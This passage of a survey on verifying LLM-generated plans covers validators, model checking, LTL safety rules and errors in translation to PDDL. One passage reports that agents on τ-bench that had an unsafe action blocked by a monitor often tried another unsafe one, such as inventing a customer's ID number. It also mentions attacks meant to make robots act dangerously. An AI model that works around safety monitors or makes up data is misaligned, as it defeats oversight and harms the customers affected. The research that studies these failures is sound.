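In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), language models translated plans into a formal notation for another program to check, and the verdicts were right about 96% of the time with GPT-5 and 52% with GPT-4o. These results suggest that current frontier models are much better checkers than GPT-4 was, but even a checker that accepts only 4% of invalid plans does not make the system sound. If 30% of a model's plans are valid and this checker accepts all of those, about 9% of the plans it accepts are invalid. When a PDDL model exists, VAL gives a more reliable verdict and takes almost no compute.

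### Blind retries and a step-by-step simulator

A simulator can check a plan while the model is still writing it. Göbel and colleagues compared this approach with plain retries on the 102 blocks-world tasks from their test of LAMA, with the same 180-second limit per task. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to limit costs.

In the first method, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again from the original prompt, without feedback on what had gone wrong. In the second method, the model worked in a simulator called PyPDDLEngine. It could list the applicable actions, carry out one, see the new state, and return to the start if it seemed to be making no progress.

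| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward (either LAMA version) | 87 | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 with retries | 65 | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku 4.5 in the simulator | 68 | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

The simulator solved three more tasks than the retries did but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Over all 102 tasks, it used about 14.4 million more tokens.

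With retries, the model needed a median of two tries on the tasks it solved and made a median of 15 on those it failed. If every try had a 30% chance of success, the median number of tries needed would also be about two, but the model would fail 15 times in a row on only one task in 200. It failed on 37 of 102 tasks, so it must have had little or no chance on most of those. It would probably have solved few of them even with many more tries.

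In the simulator, the model stopped early on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable. It had solved four of them with the retry method, so it was wrong about at least those four. Unlike a complete classical planner, it had not ruled out every possible plan before stopping.

Göbel and colleagues think the simulator helped so little because its feedback showed whether an action was applicable and what state followed, but not whether the model was getting closer to the goal. A programmer's failing test, by contrast, shows that something specific is still wrong. They suggest adding a heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal, which would give the model some of the guidance that a classical search uses.

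On the 49 tasks that every method solved, the language model's plans were mostly shorter than those of the LAMA version that keeps improving its plan. In the fifth group of ten tasks, for example, plans from the retry method averaged 78 actions and LAMA's averaged 92.6. The researchers suspect that the model was recalling solutions from its training data. Or it may have learned a simple method, such as putting misplaced blocks on the table and building the towers from there, which gives fairly short plans without search. The study did not include a test with obfuscated names, which could help to separate these explanations.

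The language model solved five of the 15 tasks on which Fast Downward ran out of time, using one method or the other, and one of its plans had 186 actions. Running all the methods and validating every plan would have solved 92 tasks, five more than Fast Downward alone.

The study used one small model in one domain and ran each method once per task. The difference between 65 and 68 could easily be due to chance, and a frontier model might make better use of the simulator.

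### Repairing a faulty plan

A system can give an invalid plan to a classical planner to repair instead of discarding it. Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues did this in *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies* with PlanGPT, a small language model they trained separately for each planning domain. If a validator rejects PlanGPT's plan, the planner LPG tries to repair it. LPG normally starts with an empty plan and repeatedly changes it to remove errors, but it can also start with an existing plan.

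The researchers tried starting from the whole invalid plan and from a shortened version that left out any loops and stopped before the first inapplicable action. If every action was applicable but the plan missed part of the goal, the shortened version ended with the last action that achieved a goal condition. The table covers only tasks on which PlanGPT had failed, and shows the average time LPG took to find its best plan within a five-minute limit. Where LPG used PlanGPT's plan, the time includes PlanGPT's own.

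| Domain | LPG from scratch | From the shortened plan | From the whole plan | Solved from the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 128.9 s | 84.9 s | 105.9 s | 97.8% |
| Driverlog | 169.6 s | 101.1 s | 126.6 s | 87.4% |
| Logistics | 104.5 s | 86.9 s | 89.9 s | 97.3% |
| Satellite | 14.8 s | 18.7 s | 18.2 s | 100% |

The shortened plan saved time in three of the four domains, and LPG solved at least 99.8% of the tasks when it started from that plan. The whole plan was less useful because LPG had trouble correcting long plans with loops or several errors. LPG on its own already solved at least 99.5% of these tasks, so the main benefit was speed. But in Floortile, PlanGPT and LPG together solved 20 tasks that neither could solve alone.

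PlanGPT's training probably explains much of this success. It learned each domain from thousands of plans generated by LPG itself, so even its invalid plans often started well. Repair helped much less with the general-purpose models that Armony and colleagues tested, whose plans usually failed near the start.

Even when the beginning of a plan can be executed, it can be useless. The first four actions of the tempting plan can be executed, but they leave the three-block task six actions from its goal. In Spanner, a beginning that leaves too many spanners behind makes the goal unreachable from that point. A repair program that always keeps the executable part of a plan would then find no solution, although the original task has one. The program must be able to discard that part and search again from the start.

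## Compliance with rules: temporal logic and model checking

A valid plan can still do something its user wants to avoid. *SLoSa*, a study of robot planning (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from the Spanner domain. A safety rule requires the worker to tighten nut 1 before nut 2, but a plan that tightens them in the opposite order also reaches the goal. To catch the violation, a checker has to compare the plan's states with the rule as well as checking preconditions and the goal.

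### Rules about a sequence of states

A plan of n actions produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_n. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about such sequences. Its original form describes sequences that never end, but plans do end, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, use a version for finite sequences. Three operators cover most rules:

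| Formula | Meaning | True at state s_i if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ is true in s_i and in every later state |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true in s_i or in some later state |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true in s_i or some later state, and φ is true in every state from s_i until then |

A plan keeps a rule if the formula is true at s₀. For the three-block task, the rule "A is not held until C is on the table" becomes

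¬holding(a) U ontable(c)

where ¬ means "not". In the six-step plan, C reaches the table in s₂, and the hand does not hold A in s₀ or s₁, so the plan keeps the rule.

A longer plan breaks the rule: unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, put A down, unstack C from B, and then continue with the last five actions of the six-step plan. In s₃, the hand holds A while C is still on B. A validator still accepts the plan because each of the ten actions is applicable and the tower is correct at the end.

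### A rule that no plan can keep

The rule "never all three blocks on the table at once" is

G ¬(ontable(a) ∧ ontable(b) ∧ ontable(c))

where ∧ means "and". The six-step plan breaks this rule in s₂, right after the hand puts C down. Another plan might still keep it.

An exhaustive search can settle the question. Starting from s₀ and using only actions that keep the rule, the hand can reach just seven states:

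- With the hand empty, C is on A or C is on B, and the third block is either on the table or on top of C. This gives four states.
- With the hand full, it holds B while C is on A, holds A while C is on B, or holds C while A and B are on the table.

The only action that leads out of these seven states is putting C down beside A and B, which the rule forbids. None of the seven is the goal state, so no plan can reach the goal without breaking the rule. Together, the seven states form an inductive certificate, like the one for the Spanner task with too few spanners.

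The rule and the goal conflict because C has to be on the table to form the base of the tower. Until C gets there, it is either in the hand or on top of A or B, so the hand cannot put A on B or B on A. The other two blocks must therefore already be on the table when C reaches it. The user has to give up either the rule or the goal.

### Planning with rules

PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, lets users write rules in the problem file. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, define five types of rule. "Always" and "sometime" correspond to G and F. "At-most-once" allows a condition to be true during only one unbroken stretch of the plan. "Sometime-before" requires one condition to have been true before another becomes true, and "sometime-after" requires one to be true at the same time as another or later. The two block rules look like this:

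```
(:constraints (and
  (sometime-before (holding a) (ontable c))
  (always (not (and (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c))))))
```

The first line is slightly weaker than the formula with "until", because a plan that never picks up A satisfies it even if C never reaches the table. This makes no difference for plans that reach the goal, since they have to pick up A and get C onto the table.

Many classical planners do not accept such rules as input, but a program can often build them into the actions. For the first rule, it could add a fact "C has been on the table", have "put-down c" make that fact true, and add the fact to the preconditions of every action that lifts A. Any valid plan for the new task also follows the rule in the original task, so a sound planner guarantees compliance just as it guarantees validity.

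A classical planner and a validator can also supply examples for training a language model. In *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the planner OPTIC solved tasks with rules such as "no block may ever stand on a fragile block", and the researchers kept only the plans that the validator VAL accepted.

### How model checking works

Model checking is a method for deciding whether a system keeps a rule in every possible course of events. Engineers use it for hardware and software, and it works for plans too:

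1. Turn the plan into a state-transition structure.
2. Turn the rule into a formula.
3. Search the structure for a path that breaks the formula.
4. If there is one, return it as a counterexample. Otherwise, report that the rule holds.

The usual formal model is a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is the set of states, S₀ contains the possible starting states, R contains the transitions between states, and L lists the facts true in each state. For the six-step plan, K is a chain of seven states. LTL model checkers normally work on infinite paths, so the last state can have a transition to itself.

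For step 3, a checker can turn the rule into a small automaton and run it alongside the structure. For the rule about holding A, the automaton starts in "waiting". It switches to "kept" if C is on the table and to "broken" if the hand holds A first. In the ten-step plan, it is still in "waiting" at s₂ and switches to "broken" at s₃. The counterexample is the plan's first three actions, which show the user where the plan breaks the rule.

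Another method, bounded model checking, searches for counterexamples with k steps by writing a logical formula and giving it to a SAT solver:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ "the path breaks the rule"

Init describes the starting state, and Trans describes the permitted transitions. If the formula has no solution, there is no counterexample of that length, though a longer one may exist.

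A single plan has only one path, so for a short rule this check takes little more work than ordinary validation. Model checking is more useful when a structure contains many paths, such as all 22 states of the three-block task and the actions between them. A user could run the checker to confirm that no path both keeps the table rule and reaches the goal. A counterexample would be a plan that does both, and the search through seven states shows that none exists.

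### Translating plans with a language model

The user may have only an English description of the task and the plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated plans from PlanBench's verification test into Kripke structures, and the model checker NuSMV checked them. Each fact became a true-or-false variable. A counter kept the actions in order, and an action's preconditions became conditions on its effects. The rule was F(goal), which means the plan eventually reaches the goal.

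The researchers also asked the same models to judge the plans without a formal model. The reported accuracy excludes translations that NuSMV could not process, but the last column counts them as errors.

| Model and method | No verdict | Reported accuracy | Accuracy over all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal model | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
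| GPT-5, formal model | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Almost all (99.4%) of the plans that GPT-5's formal models passed were valid. The formal models passed 93.3% of the valid plans, giving an F1 score (a combined measure of these two rates) of 96.3%. But both language models were more accurate when they judged plans directly, and GPT-5 took about a third as long that way.

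The study distinguishes a well-formed translation, which NuSMV can read, from a correct one, which describes the original plan and goal. NuSMV detects malformed translations because it cannot process them, but it cannot detect a well-formed translation of the wrong plan because it has no access to the English text. Some of the models GPT-5 wrote passed the check but did not fully match what the plan was meant to do.

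Even choosing F(goal) can cause such an error. If someone adds "unstack a b" to the end of the six-step plan, the plan still reaches the goal before the added step, so F(goal) is true. But that step takes the tower apart, so the plan is not valid. If the last state repeats forever, the correct formula is F G(goal), which requires the goal to become true and stay true.

A formal model still has advantages over a direct judgment, because a person can inspect it and the checker can return a counterexample. Translation is most useful for tasks that nobody has written in PDDL, but PlanBench's tasks already exist in PDDL.

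### VeriPlan and rules set by users

In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), users check the translated rules themselves. In one scenario, a family counsellor must escort three people, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room one at a time, without leaving P3 alone with either of the others.

GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts the rules from the user's request. It assigns each rule to a category, such as a fixed time or a required order, and fills in an LTL template for that category. It then translates the rule back into English for the user to confirm or correct. The user sets how strict each rule is with a slider. GPT-4 translates the plan into the input language of PRISM, a model checker, and the system checks the plan against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the system reports which one to both the user and GPT-4, and GPT-4 tries again, for up to three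 attempts in total.

The counsellor's task does have a solution. The counsellor takes P3 first, returns for P2, and brings P3 back to the waiting room. The counsellor then takes P4 across and returns for P3. One participant said they had never thought of bringing someone back until they saw it in one of the system's plans.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for the quality of its output (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not for ease of use. Without the feature for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misinterpreted their rules and they could not correct it. The ratings measure participants' opinions of the plans, and Lee and colleagues do not report how many plans kept the rules.

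The sliders make the check itself less predictable. A plan has to satisfy every rule set to 100%, but the system selects the other rules at random and is less likely to select those with lower settings. The same plan can therefore pass one check and trigger a warning on the next. Four participants said they did not understand what the percentages did.

Reviewing a rule in English does not guarantee that the formula is right. One of VeriPlan's published templates is for the rule that the meatballs cannot be cooked until someone has mixed the ingredients:

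G (¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)

The G requires the part in brackets to be true at every moment, including after the mixing is over. If "mixingMeatballIngredients" is true only while someone is mixing, the formula forbids browning the meatballs at any other time, so a sensible plan that mixes first and browns later would fail. Removing the G fixes the formula, but a user who sees only the English sentence would have no reason to object. The user also does not review GPT-4's translation of the plan.

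### Planning under many rules

LEXICON, a test set by Mantenoglou and colleagues, measures how well language models plan when they must follow rules. A program finds a shortest plan for a task, adds rules that this plan breaks but another plan can follow, and describes the task in English using fixed templates. In one example, without rules, an agent can reach a red ball in four actions. The rules require a green door to stay locked, the agent to visit room 1, and a purple box to be in room 3 at that time or later. The shortest plan that follows these rules has 14 actions.

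The researchers tested nine models on tasks from five domains, with 30 tasks for each combination of domain and number of rules. In the blocks world, OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of tasks with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Most models found no valid plan of any length for most tasks with ten rules. Models without a reasoning stage did much worse. With one rule in the blocks world, GPT-4.1 found a valid plan for only 16% of tasks.

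Extra rules also make the shortest plan longer, so the results do not show how much of the decline comes from the rules themselves. The models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably handle more rules. The classical planner SymK solved every task in the test set, usually about ten times faster than the language models, but the comparison favours SymK because the researchers used it to create the tasks.

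LEXICON's verifier converts the model's answer into PDDL actions before checking it. If a line does not match the required format, the verifier replaces it with the action that has the smallest character edit distance. This corrects harmless slips such as "pickup b", but it can also change the meaning. In the three-block task, suppose a model writes "place c" to mean putting C on the table. This is seven edits away from "put-down c" but only five from "stack c b", so the verifier would choose the wrong action and reject a correct plan. The same method could also turn a faulty plan into a valid one.

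This matters more for some models than for others. With ten rules, 47% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's blocks-world plans and 96% of its Sokoban plans contained a line that needed such a replacement. The figure for o3 was never above 3%, so the conversion cannot explain o3's decline.

### Checking robot plans against safety rules

Xu and colleagues check robot plans for format, preconditions, safety rules and goal, in that order, and classify a failed plan by the first check it fails. They use these results to train small language models that can run on a robot's own computer, penalizing unsafe plans more than safe plans that miss the goal. A successful plan receives a reward of 1 and an unreadable one −1. Plans that break a precondition receive between −0.9 and −0.7, those that break a safety rule between −0.6 and −0.4, and those that only miss the goal between −0.3 and −0.1.

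After training, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters produced fully successful plans for 70.5% to 76.0% of the tasks. Because the remaining plans failed, a robot would still need to run the same checks on each plan before carrying it out. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a small robot arm.

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), can also repair unsafe plans. It adapts general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings, expresses them in LTL, and changes an unsafe plan as little as possible. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), RoboGuard reduced unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. The starting figure is probably so high because the experiments used attacks designed to make the robot behave dangerously, so it is not typical of ordinary requests.

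A robot can also break a rule while carrying out a plan that follows it, for example by knocking over a glass that the plan never mentions. *SENTINEL* (2025) therefore checks safety rules when the model interprets them, when it writes the plan, and when a simulated robot carries the plan out.

### Blocking one action at a time

Some systems check each action just before an agent takes it, which is necessary if the agent doesn't write a complete plan in advance. But blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finds a safe way to complete the task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents often tried another unsafe one, such as inventing a customer's identification number.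 The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has repeated it.

The rule against having all three blocks on the table gives a simple example of the same difficulty. A monitor would stop the hand from putting C down beside A and B. The hand could then move among the seven remaining states forever without breaking the rule or building the tower.

Steering the model towards a permitted action can help more than only blocking the forbidden one. The survey reports that a system called Agent-C, which prevents the model from generating tokens that would break a rule, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

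### Limits of scale and of language-model judges

Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems for formally checking agents' plans handle about 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can require hundreds. The time for LTL model checking grows in proportion to

|M| · 2^{O(|φ|)}

where |M| is the size of the structure and |φ| is the length of the formula. A long formula can therefore be expensive, but a user can check ten separate rules one by one instead of joining them into a single formula.

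A written plan of 500 actions forms a structure of only 501 states in a chain, so its length alone is not an obstacle. The structure becomes much larger if it has to include everything an agent might do, or several agents acting at once. If five robots each have their own three-block task with 22 possible states, they can be in over five million combinations (22⁵).

Some systems avoid formal models by using a language model as the judge. In one study in the survey, judges found up to 90% of the errors in plans for household tasks, and up to 100% of their objections were justified. A second model revised the plans in response, and within three rounds the judge had stopped objecting to 96.5% of them. The judge could still have missed a broken rule in those plans.

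## Faithfulness: whether the formal model says what was meant

Every guarantee so far is relative to an action model. A model is faithful if it matches what its user meant and how the world behaves, but neither a planner nor a validator checks this.

For example, if the pick-up action lacks the precondition `(clear ?b)`, an optimal planner returns the impossible four-step plan for the three-block task, and a validator accepts it. A real robot would fail at the third action, because it would have to lift A from under C and B.

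The fault also makes the tempting plan valid under the faulty model. Once C is on the table and A is on B, the model lets the hand pick up B with A on top of it and stack it on C. This produces the correct tower, so someone who checked only the final state would find nothing wrong, even though a hand that can carry only one block would fail to carry out the plan.

Faults that rule out valid actions are often easier to notice. If the problem file leaves out `(handempty)`, no action is applicable at the start, and the planner reports that there is no solution. But if a delivery task leaves out a road, the planner may still find a longer route, and nobody may notice that a shorter plan exists.

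### Mistakes in hand-written models

People also make mistakes when they write formal models, so classical planners share the problem. Pereira and colleagues found one in a Floortile training task from the 2023 planning competition. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and must not enter an occupied tile. The task's starting state placed a robot on a tile but also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could move onto it. The mistake was found because LeanPlan checks the assumptions behind its proofs before it searches.

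Even the three-block task can be formalized incorrectly. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu use it to explain PDDL to newcomers in an appendix to *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*. Their domain file has a predicate `on-table`, but their problem file writes `ontable`, and the starting state omits the fact that the hand is empty. The plan they print as a possible planner output is the tempting but invalid one. A parser would catch the mismatched name but not the missing fact, because PDDL doesn't require the hand to be empty.

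### Translating a description into PDDL

Writing PDDL takes expertise, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, introduced the basic pipeline:

1. An expert writes the domain file once.
2. A language model reads an English description of a task and writes the problem file, using one worked example as a guide.
3. A classical planner searches for a plan.
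4. The language model translates the plan back into English.

They tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains and gave Fast Downward up to 200 seconds per task. The table compares the pipeline with GPT-4 writing the plan itself, both with an example. It shows the percentage of tasks with a valid plan, optimal or not.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks world | 30 | 90 |
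| Floortile | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 50 | 100 |
| Storage | 25 | 85 |
| Termes | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 |

Most of the pipeline's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 omitted facts about which tiles are connected, which made the tasks unsolvable. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved no tasks in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a predicate `(empty)` and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The hand-written example above has the same two kinds of error.

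An expert supplied the domain, so GPT-4 could not omit a precondition, but it could still misstate the starting state or the goal. In many later systems, the language model also writes the domain.

### Syntax errors and errors of meaning

A syntax error breaks the rules of PDDL, for example by using an undeclared name. Tools catch these errors reliably and can show the language model what to fix. A file with an error of meaning is well formed but describes the wrong task. According to Dantas and colleagues, older language models wrote syntactically correct PDDL more than 96% of the time on a test set called Planetarium, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning.

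Newer models do much better when they have to translate only the goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 90 goals written in everyday English by employees of their company. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals. The given domain could express only 45 of them, and the correct answer for the rest was that the domain could not express the goal.

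The models answered 92% to 96% of the requests correctly, and only one of their 540 answers had a syntax error. The most common mistake, made 18 times, was writing a formal goal for a request that the domain could not express. In the blocks world, for example, a user might ask for the heaviest block at the bottom. The domain contains no weights, so a goal such as `(on a b)` and `(on b c)` is a guess, and the planner will return a valid plan for it. An earlier prompt had led to many more such mistakes, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

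Whole domains are harder. Tantakoun and colleagues had nine models write roughly 100 domains from descriptions of their predicates and actions. They compared three methods and allowed up to three rounds of correction with a PDDL checker. The table gives percentages averaged over the nine models. The last two columns are F1 scores after correction, which measure agreement with a reference domain.

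| Method | Parses at first | Parses after correction | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 32.4 | 87.0 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action at a time | 64.9 | 93.3 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Each action in parts | 61.1 | 92.7 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

The checker raised the share of usable files to about 90%, but the preconditions still often differed from the reference. The researchers suggest that descriptions usually state an action's effects and leave its preconditions implicit. For instance, "Pick up a block from the table" describes what happens but omits the requirement that the block have nothing on it.

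An F1 score is only a rough guide to faithfulness. It combines precision, the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's conditions that the model wrote:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The faulty pick-up action has two of the three correct preconditions and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8. This F1 score is well above the averages in the table, yet the action allows impossible plans. Conversely, a redundant condition lowers the score without changing which plans are valid.

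Correcting a formal model's syntax can distort its meaning. When Tantakoun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 fix each action as soon as it was written, more files parsed, but the precondition score for the third method fell from 62.9 to 58.4. GPT-4.1 sometimes simplified an action until it passed the checker. During corrections it received only the faulty code and the error message, not the original description.

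Asking a language model to review the meaning did not help either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed actions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2. The reviewer suggested changes to 81% of the actions, and reviewers in these tests often recommended removing necessary predicates.

A program can look for some errors of meaning by their form. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a model that creates both `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same property. If leaving a tile makes it "free" but entering one requires it to be "clear", no robot can return to a tile. A parser accepts this. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) points out that the parser's feedback contains nothing about how well the domain fits the description.

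### Running the plan outside the model

Running the plan in a simulator that does not use the generated model can reveal errors of meaning. *PDDLCoder* did this for 106 tasks in four domains. The language model wrote both PDDL files from a description that named the actions but gave none of their preconditions or effects. It could call a parser and a planner while it worked, but it had no access to the simulator used for the final test. The table shows the number of tasks with each outcome for four of the six models.

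| Model | Syntax error | No plan found | Plan failed in simulator | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

A planner's success is weak evidence that the formal model is right. Fast Downward found plans using Gemma's files in 96 cases, and 31 of those plans failed in the simulator. A few failures may have come from the step in which a language model converts the plan to the simulator's format. That step worked for 98.1% of correct plans, so it cannot explain most of the failures.

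In a domain much like the blocks example, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs and can take only the top ring from a peg, but the generated PDDL often let it take a ring from under another. To catch such errors, PDDLCoder has a second language model compare the plan with the English description, without seeing the PDDL. Removing this reviewer lowered DeepSeek's success rate in the ring domain from 93.3% to 40%.

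This review worked much better than the review of PDDL actions by Tantakoun and colleagues. A plan may be easier to judge than a PDDL action because it shows what a missing precondition leads to, but the two studies also used different models and measures. The reviewer did not help in Tower of Hanoi, where success was 75% with it and 85% without. Each version ran only once per task, so a gap of two tasks out of 20 could be due to chance.

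DeepSeek solved 74.5% of the same tasks by writing the plan itself. In the ring domain it solved 96.7% this way, slightly more than with translation. However, its direct plans failed on tasks with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest task.

### Comparing models and choosing among them

If a reference model exists, a program can compare the plans it allows with those allowed by the model being checked. Oswald and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024, called heuristic domain equivalence. Tantakoun and colleagues recommend it over comparing the text of the files, since a file can look almost identical to the reference and still be wrong.

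Each model's plans have to be checked against the other model. The faulty blocks world accepts the correct six-step plan, so a test with known good plans would not expose the fault. It appears when the correct model rejects the faulty model's four-step plan. Such tests can prove that two models differ, but agreement on a limited number of plans doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

A new domain usually has no reference model, but its user can still write a few plans that should fail and check that the validator rejects them. For the blocks world, the tempting plan alone would expose the missing precondition.

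In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz and colleagues note that most translation systems rely on VAL to check syntax and rarely look for missing preconditions or unintended effects. They recommend tools that analyse the domain, including its invariants, which are conditions that should hold in every reachable state. In a correct blocks world, for instance, the hand never holds a block that has another block on it. The faulty model breaks this invariant when the hand picks up A from under C.

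A description can also have several reasonable meanings. In *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) therefore had several instances of a language model write each action, then combined the versions into possible domains. Ten instances writing four actions give 10,000 possible domains. An earlier method needed about 59 expert corrections for a single domain, and this one aimed to need none.

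Their system measures how similar each version of an action is to its English description, using a sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers trained the encoder partly on correct actions with one predicate removed, added, negated or moved, so that it would detect small faults. The system discards versions with low similarity, gives the remaining domains to a planner, and ranks the plans by the total similarity of the actions in their domain.

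In one test, a planner could find a plan for only 10.9% of 31,483 combinations of action versions. Filtering left 1,051, of which 23.0% yielded a plan. Conformal prediction set the threshold so that the filter should keep a correct version of an action 80% of the time. This limits the loss of correct versions but does not guarantee that wrong ones are removed. The 80% applies to each action separately, so if the losses were independent, the filter would keep correct versions of all four blocks-world actions only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

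Vaguer descriptions led to more interpretations. When people without planning experience described the domains, the number of combinations that had a plan before filtering rose from 3,419 to 8,039. In a domain about shelving books, some versions allowed a book to go only on another of the same category. That is a sensible reading, but some users might not want it.

Four experts ranked the resulting plans against those from a hand-written model and from Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model proposes and rates steps in a search tree. The average ranks (lower is better) were 2.97 for the new system, 1.79 for the hand-written model and 3.62 for Tree of Thoughts, so automatic ranking did not match an expert's model. In a dungeon game, the experts unexpectedly preferred plans that picked up a sword, although the goal did not require one. If players want the sword, the formal goal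 is incomplete in a way that a validator cannot detect.

### Where the variation enters

In a translation pipeline, the language model may produce different PDDL from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated GPT-4's answers as deterministic, but Balyo and colleagues note that repeated runs can differ even then. One translation of the blocks world might include `(clear ?b)` and the next might omit it. An optimal planner would then return the six-step plan for the first translation and the impossible four-step plan for the second.

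The variation ends once someone saves the files, because Fast Downward with fixed settings and no time-limit effects returns the same plan from the same files. A person can review a domain file once and reuse it for every task in the domain. Problem files change from task to task, but a language model doesn't have to write every part of them. Balyo and colleagues propose reading the starting state directly from the game under test, so only the goal needs translation.

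### Using the language model to build the planner

A language model can also write parts of the planner itself, which Katz and colleagues call using it at construction time.

Earlier systems such as Tree of Thoughts called a language model during the search to list the next steps and judge whether the goal had been reached. These systems were neither sound nor complete, and the calls were so slow that they could explore only a small part of the search space. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts usually ran out of time and solved at most 20% of the tasks in any domain.

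Thought of Search, a method from 2024, instead has the model write two pieces of code. The successor function returns the states that can follow a given state, and the goal test reports whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search then calls this code as often as it needs to. A later version, AutoToS, tests the code automatically and sends any errors back to the model. For the blocks world, the successor function might use this check:

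```python
def can_pick_up(state, b):
    return (("handempty",) in state
            and ("ontable", b) in state
            and ("clear", b) in state)
```

If the last condition is missing, the search can return the same impossible plans as with the faulty PDDL. The proof that a search is sound assumes that the transition function γ is correct, and here the generated code serves as γ. A faulty heuristic is less serious because it only affects the order in which the search explores states. The table shows what different errors can cause.

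| Error in the generated code | What the planner can lose |
|---|---|
| Heuristic gives poor estimates in a greedy search | Time |
| Heuristic marks a solvable state as a dead end | Completeness |
| Heuristic overestimates in an A\* search | Optimality |
| Successor function allows an impossible action | Validity |
| Successor function omits a possible action | Completeness and optimality |
| Goal test accepts a state too early | Validity |

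### Results with generated heuristics

*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (NeurIPS 2025) tested heuristics written by language models in eight competition domains. The prompt contained the PDDL domain, one small and one large task, and example heuristics from two other domains. Each model wrote 25 heuristics per domain in Python. The researchers tried them all on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most.

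Sampling at temperature 1 was meant to make the 25 programs differ. Of the programs from DeepSeek-R1, 8.5% crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those from a much smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The selection step removed these programs before anyone relied on them, and the chosen heuristic stayed the same afterwards.

The table shows how many of the 90 new tasks in each domain a greedy search solved with each heuristic. All three columns use Pyperplan, a planner written in Python, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

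| Domain | FF estimate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 35 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 32 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 42 | 59 |
| Total (720) | 243 | 296 | 373 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 130 more tasks than the FF heuristic and also beat Fast Downward's much faster version of FF. The largest blocks-world task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing, so the heuristics worked well beyond the sizes used to select them. The gains were uneven, and in Floortile the heuristics did worse than FF. Writing 25 heuristics with DeepSeek-R1 cost about $0.77 per domain.

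### Programs that plan without search

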